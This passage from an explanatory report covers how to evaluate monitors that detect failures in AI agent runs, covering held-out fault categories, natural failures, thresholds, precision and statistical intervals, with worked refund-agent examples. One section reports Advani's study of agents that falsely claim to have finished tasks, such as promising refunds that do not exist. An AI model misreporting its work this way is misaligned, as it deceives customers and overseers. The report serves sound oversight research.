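| Made by people | 25 of 300 | 84% | 9.5% | 0.583 |

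Most of the fall in F1 comes from anomalies being rarer in the human-labelled set, rather than from a loss of accuracy. When anomalies are rarer, the same false-alarm rate produces more false flags for every correct one. Even if the detection and false-alarm rates had stayed the same as in the larger set, F1 on 25 anomalies in 300 runs would be only 0.62.

The labels add more uncertainty. The model-made labels disagreed with the final human labels on 20 of the 300 runs, and the two people disagreed on 22. Both counts are close to the number of anomalies, which was only 25. The researchers also used the 2,646 test runs to decide when to stop training, so they warn that the higher score may be optimistic.

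The published F1 scores can't show that natural anomalies are harder to detect than artificial ones, because F1 depends on the share of anomalous runs in the test set. In *TrajAD*, Liu and colleagues trained their classifier on runs with deliberately altered steps and reported an F1 score of 0.818, averaged over normal and anomalous runs. The *OpenClawBench* detector scored 0.583, but half of the *TrajAD* test runs were anomalous. If the *OpenClawBench* detector kept the same detection and false-alarm rates, as measured against human labels, on a half-anomalous set, its F1 score would be about 0.87. A direct test would run the *TrajAD* classifier unchanged on the natural anomalies.

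*TrajAD* includes a test on a new domain. A classifier trained without any tasks set in simulated physical environments scored 0.831 on those tasks, against 0.838 for one that had trained on them. Accuracy in locating and describing the first bad step fell more, from 52.5% to 38.3%. The same procedure generated the anomalies in every domain, so the classifier may have relied partly on traces it left.

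*OpenClawBench* tests a detector on natural anomalies, but none are of an unfamiliar kind. The researchers derived all five categories from the same collection of runs, and the detector trained on all five. Three categories were rare, with 55 test examples in total. The detector flagged 33 of those 55 (60%) as anomalous but named the right category for only five, so scoring only the category names would have greatly understated how often it detected rare anomalies. It flagged 85% of the anomalies in the two common categories.

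General-purpose judges also did better when given the categories. On the human-labelled runs, a full description of the categories raised GPT-5.4's F1 score from 0.286 to 0.557, mainly by reducing false alarms. MiniMax-M3's score rose from 0.303 to 0.704. A judge can therefore do well on natural anomalies because it has been told what to look for.

Unlike Dubey's monitor, this detector worked well on a new agent model. *OpenClawBench* reports retraining it without any runs from one of the six models, then testing it on that model's runs. Its F1 score was 0.767, compared with 0.793 when training included the model, and it flagged 16.0% of runs, the same share as were anomalous. Training on five models may have helped, since Dubey had fitted the monitor to only one. However, the tasks were not new, and the paper doesn't describe keeping all runs of a task on the same side of the train-test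 split, so the detector may have trained on other models' attempts at the same tasks.

### Agents that wrongly report success

In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, Advani (2026) studied runs in which an agent claims to have finished a task but the database shows that it has not. For example, an agent might tell a customer that a refund is on its way when no refund exists. Advani calls this false success, and it accounted for 616 of 1,730 failures in simulated customer-service runs.

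A program checked the final database to determine whether each run had failed. Advani then searched the agent's closing message for phrases that claim success or admit failure. A human reader agreed with the resulting labels for 91.5% of a sample of 200 failures.

Advani trained three text classifiers, two of them based on word frequencies, to distinguish false successes from real ones. Every test used natural failures of the same category, but the tests differed in how their runs related to the training runs.

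| Test runs | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Random split | 0.91 to 0.94 |
| New agent model | 0.90 to 0.91 |
| New tasks | 0.83 to 0.85 |
| New domain (airline to retail, or the reverse) | 0.66 to 0.70 |

The classifiers' performance fell more when the tasks changed from airline to retail than when the agent model changed, probably because the classifiers relied on words specific to each domain. With 50 to 100 labelled examples of each class from the new domain, the simplest classifier's AUROC rose to between 0.79 and 0.83.

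The classifiers' input included the messages used for labelling, which could have inflated their scores. Advani tested for this by removing the closing message. The AUROC was 0.932 with the full run and 0.924 without the closing message, so the classifiers were not just reproducing the labelling rule.

Language-model judges did worse than the classifier. Advani tried five models with several prompts, and none exceeded an AUROC of 0.65. They tended to rate runs as successful when the agent sounded confident. Advani reports that, when each method flags 10% of runs, the classifier finds 72% of false successes and the best judge 13%. This comparison puts the judge at a disadvantage, because the reported precision figures imply that false successes made up about 7% of the classifier's test runs but nearly half of the judge's. Even a perfect judge that flagged 10% of its runs could find only about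 a fifth of the false successes. The AUROCs are a better comparison, and the classifier's is still higher.

A second experiment used AppWorld, the simulated set of everyday apps. The classifier distinguished agents that wrongly reported success from agents that admitted failure, with an AUROC of 0.953 on new tasks. The test included no successful runs, so it doesn't show how well a monitor would separate failures from successes.

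### A robot monitor tested on both kinds of failure

*CheckVLA* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested a monitor for simulated household robots on injected disturbances and natural failures. The monitor predicts how the robot's camera view should change after each planned action and raises an alarm when the actual view differs too much from the prediction. *CheckVLA* counted a detection as timely if the alarm came after the problem began and early enough for a repair.

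The monitor gave a timely alarm for 77.9% of the injected disturbances, such as an object knocked out of place, that would have made the robot fail. It did so for 70.4% of 186 natural failures, with a 95% interval of about 63% to 77%. This drop is much smaller than the drop for Dubey's monitor.

Most of the loss came from failures that may have been beyond repair. Two annotators who had not seen the monitor's output judged repair plausible for 139 of the 186 failures. The monitor gave a timely alarm for 109 of those 139 (78.4%) and for 22 of the other 47 (46.8%). The researchers measured timeliness slightly differently for injected disturbances, where they found the last chance of repair by trying repairs, than for natural failures, where they relied on the annotators.

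The monitor's training data also included other natural failures, so this source was not new. To test unfamiliar disturbances, the researchers removed each of three families of disturbance from training, one at a time. Timely detection of the missing family fell by 8 to 10 points, about as much as it fell on natural failures.

The evidence on false alarms is mixed. The researchers set the threshold so that about 5% of successful runs would trigger an alarm. With harmless changes, such as a briefly blocked camera, the rate rose only to 6.5%. But a separate breakdown of natural runs by risk score implies that about 24% of the successful ones scored above the threshold. That breakdown covers only runs the researchers could classify at a chosen moment, and its threshold may differ from the alarm's.

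### When the ranking carries over but the threshold does not

A monitor can fail in a new setting because it no longer gives failures higher scores than healthy runs. It can also fail when failures still score higher but its threshold is too high or too low.

Suppose a monitor gives three healthy runs surprise scores of 2, 3 and 4 and two failed runs scores of 8 and 9. A threshold of 5 separates them. In a new deployment, slower tools add 4 to every score, so the healthy runs score 6, 7 and 8 and the failed runs 12 and 13. The AUROC is still 1, but the monitor now flags every healthy run. Developers can fix this by resetting the threshold on new healthy runs, without collecting any failures. If healthy and failed runs had the same mix of scores, no threshold would separate them.

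Resetting the threshold may not be enough, even for a monitor with a good AUROC. AUROC measures how often the monitor scores a failed run above a healthy one, across all pairs, while the threshold for a 5% false-alarm limit depends only on the highest-scoring healthy runs. A monitor can rank most pairs correctly and still miss most failures at that threshold.

| Study and change | Did the ranking carry over? | Did the threshold carry over? |
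|---|---|---|
| Dubey: natural failures at high temperature | No: AUROC 0.31 to 0.42 | No: 36% false alarms, even with a matched baseline |
| Dubey: new agent model | No: 0.527, or 0.885 after refitting | No: 75% false alarms |
| Dubey: AFTraj-2K | Mostly: 0.745 | No: 4.8% of failures detected |
| Kwok and colleagues: natural incidents | Order of three models unchanged | Not applicable, but accuracy changed greatly |
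| *OpenClawBench*: new agent model | Probably: F1 0.767 against 0.793 | Yes: flagged the right share of runs |
| Advani: new domain | Partly: 0.66 to 0.70 | Not reported |
| *CheckVLA*: natural failures | Mostly: a small drop in detection | Unclear |

The *OpenClawBench* detector gives only yes-or-no verdicts, so its ranking has no AUROC. Kwok and colleagues use "ranking" to mean the order of the agents, not the order of runs by a monitor's score. A tester can correctly pick the better of two agents even if neither agent could tell a failed run from a healthy one.

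### What could explain a poor result

A monitor may score low on natural failures for at least four reasons: the failures belong to new categories, the agent is running under changed conditions, there are too few cases, or the labels are wrong. The studies differ in which of these they can rule out.

| Comparison | New category | Changed conditions | Too few cases | Weak labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
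| Dubey: natural failures at high temperature | Possible | Possible | Possible | Unlikely for missing answers |
| Dubey: new agent model | Excluded | The change under test | Unlikely | Excluded |
| Kwok and colleagues: natural incidents | Possible | Possible | Possible | Unlikely |
| *OpenClawBench*: human labels | Excluded | Excluded | Possible | Possible |
| Advani: new domain | Excluded | The change under test | Unlikely | Unlikely |
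| *CheckVLA*: natural failures | Unlikely | Possible | Possible | Possible |

The clearest evidence is that monitors' scores can drop when conditions change. They dropped sharply in both Dubey's transfer to Llama and Advani's move between airline and retail tasks, though neither change introduced a new category of failure. So a low score on natural failures doesn't show that a monitor is bad at detecting unfamiliar faults, unless the tester has also checked that it still detects familiar ones under the same conditions.

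Even a smaller difference in conditions can look like a weakness of the monitor. In another of Dubey's tests, the monitor was fitted separately to two agents and detected 57% of faults in the one using Qwen and 38% in the one using Gemini 2.5 Flash. The Gemini runs usually ended sooner after the fault. Among runs with similar numbers of steps left after the fault, the rates were 56% for Qwen and 53% for Gemini.

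The 30 high-temperature runs need a similar check. Dubey could inject loops and tool errors into the same agent at a temperature of 0.9. If the monitor missed those faults too, the temperature would be a likely cause of its poor score. If it caught them without extra false alarms, the natural failures themselves would be the more likely cause.

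## Comparing the results and stating what they show

Suppose the refund developers have run all three tests. The results below are invented and separate from the figures in earlier examples. The developers trained the full monitor on all five fault categories and scored it on 100 injected runs, 20 from each category. They then removed each category in turn from the training data, retrained the monitor, and scored it on the same 20 runs of the missing category.

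| Fault category | Full monitor | Category held out | Exposure gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool timeout | 20 of 20 | 18 of 20 | 10 points |
| Malformed result | 19 of 20 | 15 of 20 | 20 points |
| Repeated call | 19 of 20 | 6 of 20 | 65 points |
| Wrong tool | 17 of 20 | 2 of 20 | 75 points |
| Stale data | 17 of 20 | 0 of 20 | 85 points |
| All | 92 of 100 | 41 of 100 | 51 points |

Each of the six monitors flagged 10 of 200 healthy runs, a false-alarm rate of 5%. The full monitor caught 9 of 30 natural failures from March (30%) and again flagged 10 of 200 healthy runs from the same month.

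A monitor that flagged 5% of runs at random would catch one fault in 20 on average, so catching two wrong-tool calls is weak evidence that a monitor does better than chance. If the retrained monitors also flag 5% of the clean parent runs, their paired discrimination is 0.41 − 0.05 = 0.36.

### A hundred runs but only five categories

The uncertainty of the 41% depends on what the developers want to know. If they want to know how the retrained monitors would do on more runs from the same five categories, the unit is the run, and they have 100 of them:

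41% ± 1.96 × √(0.41 × 0.59 / 100) = 41% ± 10 points

If they want to know how the monitor would do on a category nobody has tried yet, the unit is the category, and they have only five observations: 90%, 75%, 30%, 10% and 0%. These have a standard deviation of about 40 points. With so few observations, the multiplier rises from 1.96 to 2.78, a value from the t distribution:

41% ± 2.78 × 40 / √5 = 41% ± 49 points

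A detection rate can't be negative, so the interval runs from 0% to about 90%.

The wide interval applies to new categories, because runs within a category tend to succeed or fail together. The retrained monitor missed all 20 stale-data runs, probably for the same reason each time. Those 20 misses are good evidence about stale data, but they are little more informative about a sixth category than one miss would be. The sixth category could turn out like timeouts or like stale data.

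Testing more runs per category would hardly narrow the margin. With 200 runs in each of the five categories, it would still be about 49 points. If the developers spread their original 100 runs over 20 categories, the margin would fall to about 20 points, assuming the new categories varied as much as the old ones. Dividing the stale-data category into ten finer ones would not have the same effect, because the ten results would probably be similar.

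Even the wide interval is only rough, because the retrained monitors' results aren't independent. Any two of these monitors share three of their four training categories. The developers also chose the five categories themselves, and faults that nobody thought of may be harder to detect.

The exposure gap is a little clearer. The same calculation on the five gaps gives 51 points, with an interval from about 9 to 93. The developers have reasonable evidence that leaving a category out lowers detection on average, but they don't know by how much.

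Evaluators of language models face the same problem when several questions concern one passage of text. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends using a standard error that accounts for these clusters of questions, and reporting the number of clusters alongside the number of questions. On one reading-comprehension benchmark, this standard error was 1.34 points, compared with 0.44 when every question was treated as independent. For the refund monitor it would be 16 points instead of 5. With only five categories, that correction alone is not enough. In simulations in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025), intervals based on the clustered standard error still contained the true value less often than they should when data were scarce, and intervals from a Bayesian model of the clusters did better.

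*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, from the US standards agency NIST, similarly distinguishes benchmark accuracy (performance on the questions in a benchmark) from generalized accuracy (performance on the wider population of similar questions). Two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy without differing significantly in generalized accuracy.

The spread between held-out groups can be just as large in real data. *Latent Undertow* (2026) tested probes, which are small classifiers that read a language model's internal activations, on 29 datasets. Under ordinary cross-validation, where every dataset contributes to both training and testing, accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.01 between splits. Holding out one whole dataset at a time raised it to between 0.25 and 0.30. Chance alone would give a standard deviation of at most 0.10, even for the smallest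 dataset, which had 25 examples.

### The worst category beside the mean

The mean of 41% poorly describes how the monitor handles any single category. A shop whose records are often out of date needs to know that the detection rate for that category is 0%. Similarly, the four detection rates in Kraishan's test of agents average 83%, but the rate for corrupted values is 59%.

The developers should therefore publish the worst category's detection rate beside the mean, with the counts behind it. Readers need the counts because the lowest of several results is partly due to chance. If the true detection rate were 41% in all five categories, the lowest of five samples of 20 would average about 28%. A result of 0 of 20 would happen only about three times in 100,000 at that rate, so chance can't plausibly explain it.

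When categories differ in size, the pooled rate mostly reflects the largest ones, while a simple average of the category rates gives a tiny category as much weight as a large one. *Latent Undertow* weighted accuracy by size because its datasets ranged from 25 to 15,000 examples. Publishing the result for every category lets readers choose their own weights. *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026), which tests classifiers of malicious prompts, reports the pooled result and the result for each held-out dataset.

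### Small samples and perfect scores

The simple "plus or minus" formula is unreliable for small samples. Bowyer and colleagues found that even with 100 questions, its nominal 95% intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time. For the 0 of 20 on stale data, it gives an interval of zero width, as if 20 runs had settled the matter. They recommend either a Bayesian interval or the Wilson interval, which for a detection rate p measured on n failures is:

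(p + z²/2n ± z √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96

For 9 of 30 natural failures, this gives (0.364 ± 0.176) / 1.128, or about 17% to 48%. The calculation assumes that the failures are independent, so if ten of the 30 happened on one afternoon when the payment provider was down, the true uncertainty is larger.

The 30% on natural failures is lower than the 41% on held-out categories, but the difference could easily be chance. The drop from 92% on familiar injected faults is too large to attribute to chance, but it could come from either new kinds of failure or different conditions.

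A perfect score also has an interval. If a monitor misses none of n faults, the 95% upper bound on its true miss rate is:

1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n when n is large

The full monitor caught all 20 timeouts, so it probably misses fewer than 14% of such timeouts. The developers would need 59 timeouts without a miss to put the bound below 5%, and 299 to put it below 1%. The bound applies only to timeouts like the ones they tested, as Bhardwaj and colleagues' result on a new kind of defect showed.

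The same formula applies to categories. In *How Many Categories Are Enough?*, Thai and Nguyen (2026) derive it for detectors that look for defects in photographs of factory products, to find how many product categories a developer must test before promising a false-alarm rate for a new one. Even with no false alarms in any tested category, a 95% guarantee needs at least 14 categories to limit the false-alarm rate to 20%, 29 to limit it to 10% and 59 to limit it to 5%. The categories must be independent random draws from one population, and the guarantee covers the average rate over new categories, not the rate in each one.

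Five categories are therefore too few to support a strong claim about misses, whatever the results. Even if the retrained monitors had caught all 100 faults, the upper bound on the average miss rate in new categories would still be at least 45%. A developer can get a tighter bound by assuming more about how categories resemble each other, but then has to defend that assumption.

Thai and Nguyen also show that a large number of images can easily hide a small number of categories. With only three or four categories to check a threshold, their method approved no threshold in any of the 960 configurations they tried. When they counted images instead, they had 72 to 191 units for each check and approved a threshold in 37% to 60% of cases, depending on the datasets. Those approvals applied to more images from the same mix of products, not to a new product.

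### How many flags are correct

Precision is the share of flags that are correct. On the test set, the full monitor flagged 92 faulty runs and 10 healthy ones, a precision of 90%. But a third of the test runs were faulty, a far larger share than in ordinary use, so the monitor's precision would probably be lower in practice.

Suppose 2% of refund runs fail. In 10,000 runs there are 200 failures and 9,800 healthy runs. At the rates measured on natural runs, the monitor flags 30% of the failures, which is 60, and 5% of the healthy runs, which is 490:

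precision = 60 / (60 + 490) = 11%

Reducing false alarms would improve precision more than detecting more failures. If the monitor caught every failure at the same false-alarm rate, precision would be only 29%. If it kept its 30% detection rate but flagged 1% of healthy runs, precision would be 38%.

Whether 11% precision is good enough depends on what happens after a flag. If a person reads each flagged run, the monitor saves work, because they find 60 failures by reading 550 runs instead of the 3,000 or so they would have to read at random. If a flag blocks the refund, 490 customers wait unnecessarily and 140 failures still go through.

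### Setting and resetting the threshold

The developers set the threshold on healthy runs that are in neither the training set nor the test set. If they score 400 such runs and flag any run that scores at least as high as the 20th highest, they are aiming for a 5% false-alarm rate. The true rate could be from about 3% to 7%, because a different 400 runs would have given a different threshold. With 100 healthy runs and a threshold at the fifth highest score, the range is about 2% to 10%. The developers therefore measure the false-alarm rate again on the test set's healthy runs.

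Very small samples also limit how strict a threshold can be. A developer who ranks a new run among k healthy runs can't aim for a false-alarm rate below 1/(k + 1), so a target of 5% needs at least 19 healthy runs. Thai and Nguyen tested a threshold based on four clean images, which allows a target of 20%. After they added noise to the test images, the threshold flagged 34% of the normal images in one dataset and was too cautious in another. Reaching the minimum number of runs therefore doesn't protect against a change in conditions.

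When healthy runs are scarce, developers can leave out one run at a time, fit the monitor to the rest and score the run they left out. Naagarajan and Streif calibrated their detectors this way, using only successful runs they trusted. Using trusted runs matters because undetected failures in the calibration set raise the threshold. If eight of the refund developers' 400 "healthy" runs (2%) were failures and all eight had high scores, the monitor would flag only 12 of the other 392, or 3%. It would raise fewer false alarms than intended but miss more failures.

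A threshold set on one deployment often fails on a new one, as Dubey's did, so developers may need to recalibrate. Recalibrating is legitimate if they use only healthy runs from the new deployment, keep those runs out of the test, and write down the rule for choosing the threshold before they see any test scores. Choosing the threshold that catches the most test failures is legitimate only if they then test the monitor on new failures.

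If the developers recalibrate the monitor, they should report results from before and after, because recalibration changes what they can claim. Suppose the monitor moves to a second shop, where it catches 18 of 30 failures but flags 60 of 200 healthy runs. After the developers reset the threshold on 400 healthy runs from that shop, it catches 11 of 30 failures and flags 10 of 200 healthy runs. They can then say that the monitor catches about a third of failures there once somebody has supplied 400 healthy runs, but not that it works unchanged in a new shop. They should also say whether they changed only the threshold or refitted the monitor, since refitting can change which runs get the highest scores.

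### The strongest justified sentence

The wording of a conclusion should match what the test held out. *Agentic self-driving microscopy benchmarks support qualification but do not necessarily generalize* (2026), a study of AI agents that operate microscopes, is a good example. The researchers analysed how well an agent's configuration predicts whether the agent passes a benchmark test. When they held out configurations but kept the tests, they described the result as interpolation to new configurations of known tasks. They described it as generalisation to unseen tasks only when they held out whole tasks. They also repeated the held-out-task analysis without the tests that nearly every configuration passed, in case easy tests were hiding a difference. For the refund monitor, leaving out timeouts lowers the held-out detection rate from 41% to 29%.

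In this table, "high" and "low" refer to detection rates at the same acceptable false-alarm rate. The developers should set the cutoff between them before the tests.

| Known categories | Held-out categories | Natural failures | Strongest justified sentence | Likeliest next step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | Not tested | Not tested | The monitor detects new examples of the fault categories its developers chose. | Hold out each category in turn. |
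| High | Low or uneven | Low | The monitor detects the categories it trained on, but misses most faults in some new categories and most natural failures in this sample. | Read the missed natural failures and inject the most common kinds. |
| High | High | Low | The monitor detects injected faults from these held-out categories, but misses most of this agent's natural failures. | Pass clean runs through the injector, and inject familiar faults under the conditions of the natural runs. |
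| High | Low | High | The monitor detects most of the failures this agent has now, but not most faults from the held-out categories. | Sort the natural failures by category, and retest when the tools or model change. |
| High | High | High | The monitor detects injected faults from these held-out categories and most natural failures in this deployment. | Try faults written by outsiders, then another deployment. |
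| Low | Any | Any | The monitor does not reliably detect the faults it trained on. | Check that the faults fired and left evidence in the log. |

A monitor that passes on held-out categories but fails on natural runs may be detecting traces that the injector leaves in every category. Its threshold may also be wrong for the natural runs, or those runs may differ in some other way. If the two checks in the table rule out these explanations, the held-out categories probably didn't represent the kind of fault in the natural runs.

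When a monitor shows the reverse pattern, failing on held-out categories but passing on natural runs, it is usually because most natural failures come from familiar faults, such as timeouts. Detecting those may be all the shop needs for now, but the result could change if the shop replaces its payment provider.

The refund developers' results match the second row. They could write: "At a false-alarm rate of about 5%, the monitor caught 92 of 100 injected faults from the five categories it trained on. When we held out each category in turn, it caught 41 of 100, ranging from 18 of 20 timeouts to 0 of 20 cases of stale data. It caught 9 of 30 natural failures from March (95% interval 17% to 48%)." They should not write that the monitor detects 41% of unknown faults, because five categories are too few to estimate that rate.

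### A reporting checklist and a draft vocabulary

Evaluators differ in what they disclose, as *What information should AI evaluators share?*, published by Canada's industry department (ISED), acknowledges. Two Internet-Drafts, which are working documents of the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops internet standards, come closest to providing a common vocabulary for testing fault monitors. *Benchmarking Terminology for Output Behavior Fault Detection* (Gaikwad, 2026) defines the terms, and *Benchmarking Methodology for Output Behavior Fault Detection* (Gaikwad, 2026) sets out the test procedures. Both are first versions by one independent author, have not been adopted as standards, and expire in February 2027.

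This checklist compares what the refund developers should report with what the drafts ask for.

| What to report | Refund monitor | Gaikwad's drafts |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen version | Hash and date | Full configuration, frozen before the first trial |
| What each fault category contributed to the monitor | Exposure record | Nothing |
| What each test held out | Five categories, one at a time | Nothing |
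| Counts by category, with the mean and the worst | 18, 15, 6, 2 and 0 of 20; mean 41%, worst 0% | Counts for each fault class and severity |
| False alarms | 10 of 200 healthy runs for each monitor | Number of false alarms and length of observation |
| Threshold rule and any recalibration | 20th highest of 400 healthy scores; no recalibration | The threshold; any change starts a new test series |
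| Natural failures | 9 of 30, with source, sampling and labelling | Nothing |
| Precision in use | 11% if 2% of runs fail | Nothing |

Some of the drafts' rules would improve many published tests of agent monitors. The drafts require developers to declare in advance what counts as a detection and to report a false-alarm rate with any detection delay they publish. They also require at least 20 trials for each combination of fault class, severity, pattern over time and traffic level. That is enough to reveal a large weakness, but even if a monitor detected the fault in all 20 trials, its true miss rate could still be as high as 14%.

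The drafts cover a different kind of monitor, which watches a whole language-model service for changes in rates, such as the share of requests the model refuses. Gaikwad therefore counts false alarms per unit of time, whereas the refund developers count them per healthy run. In the drafts, a fault's class depends on which rate changes, whatever the cause. Stale data and a misread policy would belong to the same class if both led to more unsupported answers, so a fault with a new cause but a familiar symptom would not count as new.

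The drafts cover only injected faults. Developers can also estimate the share of production faults that a monitor detects, because an agent's log includes the runs that the monitor didn't flag. They can read a random sample of those runs, as the refund developers did for March, although they will miss failures that they can't recognise. Gaikwad argues that nobody can measure this share from production records, because undetected faults leave no trace. That is true of records that list only alerts.

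Neither draft distinguishes the fault classes that developers used to build the monitor from those they did not. The term "detection coverage" means the share of injected faults of one class and severity that the monitor detects, which for stale data would apply to both the full monitor's 17 of 20 and the retrained monitor's 0 of 20. The required fields include the thresholds and the version of any judge model, but not the faults used to build the monitor, so a reader could not tell which of the two results came from a test on an unfamiliar class.
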